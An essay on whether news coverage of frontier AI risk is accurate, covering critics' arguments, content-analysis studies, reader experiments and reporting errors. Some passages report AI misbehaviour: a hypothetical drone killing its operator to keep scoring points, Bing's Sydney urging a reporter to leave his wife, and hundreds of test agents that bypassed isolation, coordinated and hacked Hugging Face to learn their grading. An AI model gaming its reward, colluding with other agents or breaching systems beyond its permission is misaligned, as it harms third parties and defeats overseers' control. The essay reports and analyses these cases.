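# Does mainstream journalism cover frontier AI risk well, or distort it?

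## What do critics say is wrong with news coverage of AI risk?

News coverage of AI risk is what general news outlets and the technology press publish about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, built by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some researchers, many of them employees of those companies, think these systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, a danger usually called existential risk. People who fear it often have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all or nearly all of the mental work a human can do. Others think extinction warnings are mostly speculation, and that reporters should focus on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance.

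The argument over how the press covers AI risk intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) wrote that his might be the first AI warning to reach the mainstream. Later that month, the Irish Times columnist Hugh Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that media coverage had left people short on answers. In *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, an episode of WNYC's On the Media, the New Yorker writer Joshua Rothman discussed two rival stories about AI, one that maximises its power and one that minimises it, and how believers in either may misunderstand the technology.

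Some critics accuse reporters of dismissing the danger of AI, and others accuse them of exaggerating it. A third group says reporters print whatever AI companies tell them, good or bad.

### Dismissiveness

Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, a newsletter on AI news and policy. In 2024 he was also grants director at Tarbell, a nonprofit that trains and pays AI reporters, partly with money from donors who worry about AI risk. He told Daniel Filan, in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, a podcast episode of January 2025, that journalists tend to do one of two things with the belief that AGI is near. They take it for marketing, or they write it up as a curiosity, a strange thing that some people happen to think. Filan offered a comparison: magazines profile Christians who expect the end times, but nobody writes a column on which presidential candidate would bring the Second Coming sooner. To write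 that column, Hashim answered, a journalist would have to take the belief on board to some degree, and most don't. (A column on the candidates and AI catastrophe did appear a few days after they recorded the conversation.)

In *The media reckons with AGI*, an essay for the journalism site Nieman Lab, Hashim compared coverage of AGI with early coverage of climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made warming was real and dangerous. For decades afterwards, Hashim wrote, journalists treated the science as one side of a debate, and the public and politicians took the problem less seriously than they should have. He feared the same would happen with AGI, because most journalists responded to it with "an eyeroll and a scoff". He asked newsrooms to stop calling AGI talk a marketing stunt, expand their coverage, and investigate what police forces, armies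 and governments would do with such a technology.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Hansen had a long record of measured temperatures. Believers in near-term AGI had fast progress on tests and the opinions of the people who build the systems, as well as those of a few eminent scientists outside the companies, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hashim conceded to Filan that technologists have promised to change the world many times and often delivered nothing, and he called reporters' scepticism justified. He wants reporters to treat AGI as a hypothesis and work out what would follow from it, which is a reasonable request even if the believers turn out to be wrong.

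Max Read, a technology critic, denies that the press is dismissive. In the Columbia Journalism Review's interview *Q&A* (2025), he said that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest papers are plainly not sceptics. His interviewer had named several writers who were urging colleagues to take AGI seriously, including Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose of the New York Times. Read suspects that such writers overestimate how much scepticism they face because so many people reply to them calling AI a scam. Hashim was talking about most journalists and Read about the famous ones, so they may both be right.

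Read also objects to the word AGI. He says it has no agreed definition that can be measured, and that journalists who announce it is coming help the companies raise money. He has a point about the definition, since Hashim has used two. Hashim told Filan that AGI would do all or very nearly all of what a human can do, but in his essay it needed only to match people "across a wide range of cognitive tasks", which is a much looser definition. He also wrote in the essay, in December 2024, that many people in the industry expected AGI within two years. Those two years have now passed, and the forecast looks reasonable by the looser definition and early by the stricter one.

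Kelsey Piper's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument in early 2026, criticizes a June 2025 Atlantic article by Tyler Austin Harper for repeating a stock claim, that language models produce text "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. She says the claim is popular with newspapers. It sounds technical, and if it were true, readers could ignore both Silicon Valley's sales talk and the safety warnings.

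Piper's answer is partly a demonstration. When she typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old model trained only to predict the next bit of text, it continued the sentence with invented history and never answered the question. Developers train today's chatbots further, first to follow instructions and then, by reinforcement learning, to prefer accurate answers and answers that users like. Piper credits this later training with almost all of the intelligent behaviour people see. Claude, Anthropic's model, had installed GPT-2 for her within five minutes while editing a video game's code in another window.

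A reader commented under the article that every language model, at every stage, still predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and that later training only shifts the odds. That describes the mechanism correctly, but it doesn't follow that the system can't notice its own mistakes or work for long stretches without supervision. Piper, who had just watched one do both, is really objecting to that inference, and she is right.

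### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term *criti-hype* in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He argued that when a company exaggerates what its product can do, critics who dislike the company accept the exaggeration because a powerful product makes for a more serious warning. They then replace the promised benefit with a danger. In his view, this teaches readers both to fear the product and to believe in it, and draws attention away from the duller problems that the technology really causes. His examples included Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, both about internet companies that use data to steer people's behaviour. The companies had long boasted of this power to advertisers, but Vinsel thought the evidence for it was thin and that Zuboff and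 the film-makers had taken the claim on trust.

In this original sense, someone who commits criti-hype is an outsider with no product to sell. Later writers applied the word to insiders. Vice, whose technology desk admitted that it was fond of criti-hype itself, used the word for talk of AI firing all the nuclear weapons, and hinted that people who say such things are selling something. Ioan Marc Jones defined it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech" in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an October 2026 essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug. He applied it to Coxon and to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at 10% or more. Jones complained that journalists repeat these round numbers and seldom ask for evidence.

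The two meanings need different checks. Vinsel accuses people of credulity, which can be tested by checking whether the product can do what they say. Jones's accusation that people are advertising is a claim about their motives.

AI ethics scholars, who put present harms first, had been making a related argument for years. In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They said that talk of hypothetical future minds draws attention away from companies that exploit workers, take other people's data and gather power. After Coxon's resignation, the same argument appeared widely in the press. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointed to data centres and AI in war, while Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) treated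 the extinction threat as a way to misdirect opposition and regulation. The technology reporter Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, directly blamed the press for letting the industry talk it into spreading doomsday claims. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called AI extinction a story that the industry had imposed.

Émile P. Torres, a former member of the movement that produced much of the extinction literature, makes a different criticism from these, though people often group them together. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) accuses journalists of giving a platform to people whose beliefs they have never studied. Torres calls those beliefs TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism and effective altruism, and names Piper, Hashim and Klein among the handful of journalists who know about them.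 Torres argues that the founders of the AI companies set out to build a posthuman utopia and that profit became important only later, which is close to the opposite of calling AI risk a marketing stunt. Torres even expects extinction if the companies build a superintelligence that shares their aims.

A warning about AI risk can help the company whose staff give it and still be true, just as news of real burglaries helps firms that sell locks. Anyone who wants to dismiss the warning because it is good for business has to show that it is false or that the speakers don't believe it, and pointing to a commercial benefit doesn't show either.

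Most of the evidence suggests that insiders who warn about AI risk are sincere, which counts against the marketing theory. Coxon gave up his job, and he wrote in a post that the fear "is not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone it down for the press. TPT, a public television station in Minnesota, quoted the post on air. Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood. Coxon and Marks are insiders vouching for insiders, but Torres, a critic of these insiders, also thinks their beliefs are real.

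Sincere people can still be wrong, because colleagues who talk to each other constantly can share a mistake. Senior staff may know more, or may just have worked there longer. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have failed. This is a better objection than the one about sales because somebody could check the predictions one by one, though the sceptics' predictions would have to be checked in the same way.

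A modest version of the charge still holds. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that extinction warnings can also promote the technology by implying that it is extraordinarily powerful. That seems right. A warning can be sincere and correct and also help the company's share price, and a reporter who knows this will look for a source with no financial stake.

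### Repeated publicity

In *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2022) described failings that mostly involve trusting what companies say. They analysed more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, according to *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They didn't report how often each pitfall appeared, so the list doesn't show how common these failings are.

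Their fullest example is a December 2019 New York Times feature about Bakpax, a schoolwork-marking program that shut down in May 2022. They found 19 problems in the 1,500-word article. Nearly all the sources were company spokespeople, and the reporter reused phrases from the company's publicity, such as the claim that Bakpax could "read students' handwriting". The reporter wrote that the auto-grader "teaches itself how to score", but it actually compared pupils' answers with correct answers that people had entered. The reporter also cited a study that never mentions machine learning to support a claim about machine learning. The article mentioned privacy only briefly and quoted the developer's reassurance.

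All of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples date from before ChatGPT, and most are stories that oversell a product. The same reporting habits matter for coverage of risk, since a company researcher who warns of extinction is as much an interested party as a spokesman who promises better grades. Kapoor and Narayanan mention extinction only at the end of their post, where they write that stories of AI wiping out humanity overshadow current problems such as bias.

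Parts of the list are out of date because models now act as agents, which means that someone gives them a goal and they carry out the steps on a computer by themselves.

| Group | Pitfalls | How they stand in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed comparison with humans | 1 attributing agency to AI; 2 robot pictures; 3 comparison with human intelligence; 4 comparison with human skills | 2 and 3 still apply; 1 and 4 need rewriting |
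| Hyperbolic or wrong claims | 5 hyperbole; 6 comparison with historical transformations; 7 unjustified forecasts; 8 false claims about a tool; 9 misreported studies; 10 deep-sounding words for banal actions | All apply where a story gives no evidence |
| A platform for the self-interested | 11 company staff as neutral parties; 12 reused publicity terms | Both apply, to warnings as well as promises |
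| Limitations left out | 13 no limitations; 14 limitations buried; 15 critics cast as "skeptics"; 16 human labour played down; 17 bare performance numbers; 18 AI as an inscrutable black box | 13 to 17 apply; 18 applies in part |

Kapoor and Narayanan counted it as a pitfall to describe AI as acting without human supervision, or to imply that it soon might. But Piper describes Claude doing this when she told it that her video game had crashed. It found the screenshot, read the error message and repaired the code while she did her job. A reporter who writes that an agent broke into a server or deleted a file may also be stating facts. The pitfall is still a useful warning about motives, which reporters can rarely observe, and about responsibility, since a company built the agent and someone started it. Kapoor and Narayanan's fourth pitfall rests on their remark that AI tools work only "in a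 narrow range of settings", which no longer describes frontier models.

It is harder to judge whether journalists should call AI a "black box". Kapoor and Narayanan called the phrase a category error that lets developers avoid responsibility. But one of their readers asked whether it might be fair for large language models, and Jones, who doesn't want to excuse anyone, complains that the companies may be unable to show how their systems work. If developers can't explain a model's behaviour, journalists should report that and also ask why they released it.

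### Doomerism

Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI fast under few legal limits, accuse the press of amplifying "doomers", an unfriendly word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Many technology investors agree. The investor Marc Andreessen set out the wider argument in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the fear of AI a moral panic and compared those who spread it to the supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, who included Baptists who believed in the cause and bootleggers who stood to make money from it. In his comparison, the bootleggers are AI companies that want regulation to keep out rivals.

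Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology coverage, makes a more detailed case against the press in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She argues that news outlets have an incentive to run frightening stories, and cites a Guardian writer who said in 2023 that the paper's piece on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as the one on best cases. She also argues that reporters leave out where many of the warnings come from. Many come from two overlapping movements: the rationalists, who gather around the web forum LessWrong and try to reason better, and the effective altruists, who try to work out where charity does most good. Three rich men, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for much of the network that came out of these movements, and news stories seldom mention it. Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is warning,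 what ideas shaped the warning and who pays. She also wants them to cover outcomes other than utopia and apocalypse, stop writing that AI "wants" things, and quote more moderate people who bring evidence.

Her questions are good, and they apply equally to the other side. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI, so it too has an interest in bills like SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Hashim told Filan that he had worked on a story about "very misleading claims" the firm made about that bill.

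Weiss-Blatt wrongly treats the origin of an idea as a reason to reject it. She calls the extinction scenarios "riddled with holes" but, instead of explaining the holes, says that validity hardly matters at this point. She also separates optimists who build from doomsayers who try to stop them, though many of the people who warn about AI are building it. Earlier, she herself quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasting in 2024 that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

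Conservative media critics also allege a political motive. Jorge Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, accused the "Elitist Media" of what looked like a campaign for regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own benefit. His evidence was that ABC and NBC had echoed "hysterical fears" in their evening newscasts. But he praised CBS, the other big network, for letting viewers decide for themselves, which weakens his claim of a campaign.

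### What anyone can check

Much of the dispute over news coverage depends on how dangerous AI is, which nobody can find out by reading newspapers, but some criticisms don't depend on that. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) says the media too rarely distinguish between what a source can testify to and what he is speculating about. His example is Coxon, who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon can testify to what people there think, but he is speculating when he says that humans may not be here in five years. Marcus thinks that prediction is absurd, though he defended Coxon against smears.

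Holding a story to that standard doesn't require a view on the size of the risk. The Bakpax grader did not teach itself, however large or small the danger from AI is. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and a reporter who prints it ought to ask how he arrived at it and report the answer, even if it is disappointing. Without Coxon's name attached, "AI could kill us all by 2030" reads as the news outlet's own claim rather than one person's. Who funds a warning is often on public record too, though how much space a short news story should give to it is a matter of taste.

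Tone and prominence, by contrast, can't be judged without an estimate of the risk. If Hubinger is roughly right, nobody could fairly call ABC hysterical for leading with the subject every night, but if the true figure is close to zero, even one night was too many. Bonilla's complaint about the evening news therefore depends on the size of the risk, as does Hashim's demand, which he made conditional, that newsrooms give AGI attention to match its importance.

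## How has coverage changed since 2014, and what do studies of it find?

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles with AI as a main subject in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. They found very few from 2010 to 2015, a rise to a peak in 2019, a dip, and then a steep climb in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

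### From Hawking to the extinction statement

The first famous warnings came when few reporters covered AI. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to summoning a demon. The Washington Post put the demon in its headline. Musk's suggestion that governments should oversee the technology was less prominent. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the new software that helped him communicate, and he added that the simple AI of the day had proved very useful. The BBC printed his reasoning that machines might redesign themselves ever faster while humans evolve slowly, but other outlets mostly repeated the "end of the human race" line.

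Neither man was an AI researcher, and much of the press treated the warnings as news about two celebrities. Readers who wanted the argument at length had to go to *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that came out that summer. Musk had recommended it on Twitter.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Reuters headline referred to "Elon Musk and others", and the others included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent researchers in the field. The signatories raised concerns about propaganda and job losses first, then about losing control of civilisation. They also called for audits, liability rules and a way to mark AI-made content. The pause and the famous names got most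 of the attention. Reporters didn't discover until April that Musk had registered his own AI company in March.

A week after the letter, Time published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on AI risk for two decades and thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News read those words out at a White House briefing, and people in the room laughed. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, remarked on his delivery before describing the government's work on AI. Doocy gave none of Yudkowsky's reasons, which made the prediction easy to laugh at. Other coverage focused on Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb a rogue data centre and often left out that he meant this as a way to enforce an international treaty.

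On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and partly regretted his life's work. Its headline called him "The Godfather of A.I.", a nickname that journalists also give to Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him. Readers could see from the label why Hinton was worth hearing, but not that the three men disagreed. LeCun thought the fear of an AI takeover was ridiculous. The article did mention that many of Hinton's students and colleagues considered the threat hypothetical. Hinton complained on Twitter that the article implied he had left to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without worrying about the effect on the company.

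At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Reporters stressed the word "extinction" and the oddity that some signatories were building the technology they warned about. The statement included no probability, explanation of how extinction might happen, or policy proposal, so a story that relied on it had little to report beyond who had signed.

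By November 2023 the British government was holding a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how institutions assess risk, describes and criticises a backlash in the press. Nature's editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a week later the Washington Post called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" from the fringes of tech culture. Felix Simon, a journalism researcher at Oxford, told the Columbia Journalism Review that news about a new technology often starts with promises and then splits into two extremes.

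### Tone before ChatGPT

A few famous headlines are a poor guide to ordinary coverage, so several research teams have used content analysis, in which they categorize a sample of articles by fixed rules and count the results.

Most of the early research found coverage that suited the industry. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, an essay for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies in which Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found a large increase in reporting on AI, most of it positive and concerned with economics. The institute's own 2018 study of British media found that nearly 60% of articles were tied to a company's product, initiative or announcement, and that industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. Nielsen also reports that technologists complain in private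 about relentless negativity and "killer robots", but on these figures such stories, though they exist, were not typical.

Vicsek and colleagues looked more closely at the last year before ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded 208 articles centrally about AI that the three American dailies published from July 2021 to June 2022. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The tone was cautious in that few articles made grand claims and more expressed disappointment. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five articles mentioned fear of mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake.

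Sober coverage can still mislead. In June 2022 a Wall Street Journal article reported that researchers thought it was time to reset expectations of AI, and ChatGPT came out five months later. The newspapers rarely used the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" that year, and mostly to criticise them as unrealistic. This gives some support to Hashim's complaint that coverage is dismissive, since readers of these papers had little warning of how fast AI would improve over the next four years.

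### How often stories mention extinction

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied which AI dangers the press covers. They collected 42,853 English-language online articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 16,312 that reported a harm from AI and sort the harms into categories. Of those articles, 50.6% mentioned a societal risk, such as lost jobs or election lies, and 32.9% mentioned a legal one, such as a breach of privacy. Existential risk, which included extinction and loss of control, appeared in 7.24% of them, or roughly 3% of all the articles collected.

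The figures are approximate. Allaham and colleagues couldn't retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they had links to, mostly because of paywalls and dead pages. GPT-4o agreed only moderately with the human coders, with an F1 score of 0.60, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. The researchers dropped six of their twelve categories because the model handled them badly, but kept existential risk. If the true share for existential risk were twice as high, it would be about level with privacy, which appeared in 13.6% of the articles, but still well behind economic harms, at 25.3%.

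Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%. This doesn't fit Bonilla's view that doomerism is a vice of the "Elitist Media", although he was writing about television in 2026.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) then compared six countries over the same period, using 12,385 articles that reported harms. It used a different list of risks, from an MIT repository, and GPT-4o sorted harms into those categories much more reliably, with an F1 score of 0.90. The emphasis varied by country. Economic and environmental harms were the most common in South Africa, appearing in 44.6% of articles, while malicious uses such as cyberattacks and disinformation were the most common in Britain, appearing in 38.0%.

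In the United States, emphasis also varied with an outlet's politics. Outlets that the rating site Media Bias Fact Check places on the right mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles about harms, compared with 36.2% for outlets on the left. For discrimination and toxic content, the figures were 36.1% and 24.9%. The two sides often described different things. Outlets on the right wrote about AI that favoured left-wing sources, or about Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour. Outlets on the left wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about police who arrested a heavily pregnant woman after a false facial recognition match. When covering the safety of AI systems, outlets on the left tended to write about weak guardrails, and those on the right about extinction or loss of control. Only 5.8% of the American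 sample, about 460 articles, came from outlets on the right, so the percentages for that group are the least certain.

### Is North American news unusually gloomy?

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), co-written by Andrew Piper of McGill University, not the journalist Kelsey Piper, compared tone across regions. The researchers gathered 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI, and the other 4,000, used for comparison, came up in the same search but were about other subjects. The researchers used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to state the moral of each story, as if it were a fable, and reduce it to a few keywords. Scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed were more common in North America than elsewhere, while prosperity, progress and cooperation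 were less common.

The models rated 33.1% of North American articles about AI as negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But they also rated 40.8% of the North American comparison articles as negative. Piper and Pearman conclude that North American newspapers are more negative in general and that this explains most of their caution about AI. When they adjusted for how negative each article was, North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

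The conclusion is plausible, but this adjustment is weak evidence for it. The published prompt asked the models how a story portrayed AI. Adjusting for the answer removes negativity about AI itself, which is nearly the same as the caution that Piper and Pearman wanted to explain. The question also suits the comparison articles poorly, since some of them may barely mention AI. The choice of outlets matters too, because one of the two Chinese sources is China Daily, which the Chinese state runs. Newspapers that can't freely criticise a national priority will seem more positive about it than newspapers that can.

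### Why the findings seem to conflict

Some of these studies describe coverage as positive and others as cautious or negative, partly because they cover different years. Most of the research Nielsen summarises predates the generative AI boom. Even among later studies, according to Vicsek and colleagues, some found more emphasis on risk after ChatGPT, while another found that positive coverage still dominated.

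The mix of outlets can reverse a study's result. The Wall Street Journal supplied 100 of the 208 articles in the study by Vicsek and colleagues, and 58% of its articles stressed benefits. In the other two newspapers combined, 46% of articles stressed costs and 34% stressed benefits. Allaham and colleagues relied mainly on free websites, so they largely missed the subscription newspapers that the other two teams studied.

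How researchers select articles also affects their results. Vicsek and colleagues selected articles that mentioned AI in the title or first paragraph, which brings in many stories about products. Allaham and colleagues excluded every article that didn't mention a harm, so their percentages can't show whether coverage as a whole was positive. Researchers at Bar-Ilan University found an apocalyptic tone in news about ChatGPT and politics, which is less surprising given that they chose a subject full of worries about elections and disinformation. One of the university's examples is an accurate NPR warning that ChatGPT can confidently state made-up things.

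The studies differ most in what they count as a risk. Vicsek and colleagues counted statements that AI performed badly as a cost. Piper and Pearman classed morals about privacy, fairness or trust as cautionary. In the six-country study, extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. Quoting that figure as the share of stories about catastrophe would be badly wrong, because the category also includes chatbots that make mistakes. The same total can therefore include stories that AI is too clumsy to be useful and stories that it may take over the world, which are nearly opposite claims.

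The figures don't support the claim that extinction dominated AI coverage, though all the samples end by October 2024. Counting articles also gives a short item on a website the same weight as the lead story on the evening news, so extinction may still have dominated the most prominent stories.

### Effects on readers

AI ethics scholars object to extinction stories partly because they expect such stories to distract people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British, between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short opening text. A second group read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read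 nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if such headlines distracted people from those harms. The 0.12 rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

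In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment didn't reproduce this result. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

This is good evidence against the idea that worry about one danger quickly drives out worry about another. It is weaker evidence against critics' usual distraction argument, which is also about legislators' time, research money and newspaper space. Those are limited in a way that concern is not, and a survey of readers can't measure them. The counts by Allaham and colleagues do suggest that present harms were not close to disappearing from newspapers.

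Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, looked for a moral panic over ChatGPT in the Netherlands, meaning a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. They followed people's ordinary news reading, analysing 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and surveying a panel of adults four times over the same months (1,212 usable respondents at the start, 750 at the end). They found no sign of a panic. The overall tone of the articles stayed level, and the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell.

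News made people aware of ChatGPT. The proportion who had heard of it rose from 56% to 88%, and people who saw more coverage learned of it sooner. The researchers' model predicted that, among people who hadn't yet heard of it, 54% of those who saw a lot of coverage would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those who saw little. But the tone of the outlets people used had no detectable effect on whether they thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse, and opinion became slightly more favourable over the year.

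Dubèl and colleagues estimated exposure from the outlets people said they usually read, so they didn't know which articles anyone had seen. They also asked about ChatGPT's effect on society, not extinction. They acknowledge that a year without a panic is a poor test of whether the press can cause one. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read five headlines on one theme and answered immediately, while Dutch readers came across stories about ChatGPT among hundreds of others. Neither study tested anything like weeks of heavy coverage, such as those after Coxon's resignation, which fall somewhere between these two conditions.

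## How accurately have reporters described alarming AI events and warnings?

### A simulation that never took place

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a drone in a simulation. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could tell it to hold fire, so it killed the operator. When its trainers took points away for that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. The society summarised the talk in a blog post, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films, was here already. People on Twitter found the post about a week later. At the start of June Vice, whose headline used the phrase "goes rogue", the Guardian and other outlets reported the simulation as a test that had really taken place.

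The early reports relied on a single source, a summary of Hamilton's talk that gave no date for the test and didn't name the software. A call to the Air Force would probably have stopped the story, because when Insider asked, a spokeswoman denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to," he said, since the outcome was plausible anyway. Vice and the Guardian soon rewrote their headlines, but people who had seen the originals in a friend's post wouldn't necessarily see the corrections. The story may have spread so widely because specialists do worry about AI systems that are rewarded for the wrong thing.

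### Words and pictures that suggest a mind

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google said the evidence didn't support him, and later fired him. Lemoine's published transcript combined several conversations, and one of his questions assumed that LaMDA would like more people to know it was sentient. When the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her this was because she had never treated it like one. That exchange is the most useful part of the article because it suggests that LaMDA gave each of them the answer their questions invited. A retelling that quotes only LaMDA's statement that it feared being switched off would omit this evidence.

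Kevin Roose of the New York Times spent two hours in February 2023 with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. His reporting was good, but the newspaper put "I want to be alive" in the headline of the transcript, which suggested that the chatbot was sentient. Roose wrote that he knew it wasn't, and that he had pushed it, partly by asking about its "shadow self", an idea from the psychologist Carl Jung. Because the Times printed the whole conversation, readers could see which questions had led to which answers. The behaviour was also a real fault in a product offered to the public, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

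Pictures can mislead in the same way. Better Images of AI, a nonprofit project that began in 2021, gives editors free alternatives to the usual Terminators, white humanoid robots and glowing blue brains, which have little to do with, say, a program that sorts job applications. Kapoor and Narayanan also list robot pictures among their eighteen pitfalls. The project can do little when a source brings up the Terminator. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) used Coxon's remark that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'" to sum up the interview.

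### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scoring them, rather than stealing the answers.

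Many headlines used the word "rogue", and Fortune was still using it in October, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The word suggests that the agents had stopped serving their developer, but most of them seem to have been working on OpenAI's test by methods that nobody had allowed. Wanting to see the marking scheme is very different from plotting against humanity. "Rogue" can also understate the danger, because it suggests a single stray agent, and 700 agents attacking a company together is worse than that. CNN's August headline, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, was better because it named the developer, the act and the setting.

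Some descriptions went further than "rogue". In *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (Prévost, 2026), the French media critic Thibault Prévost wrote about what he called a media panic that delighted the industry, and he listed hacking by a "civilisation" of machines as part of it.

On 23 September the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, posted a reminder on X that "artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand" and told journalists to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. Two weeks earlier, the AP's own report on Coxon, which MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), had mentioned concerns about "models going rogue".

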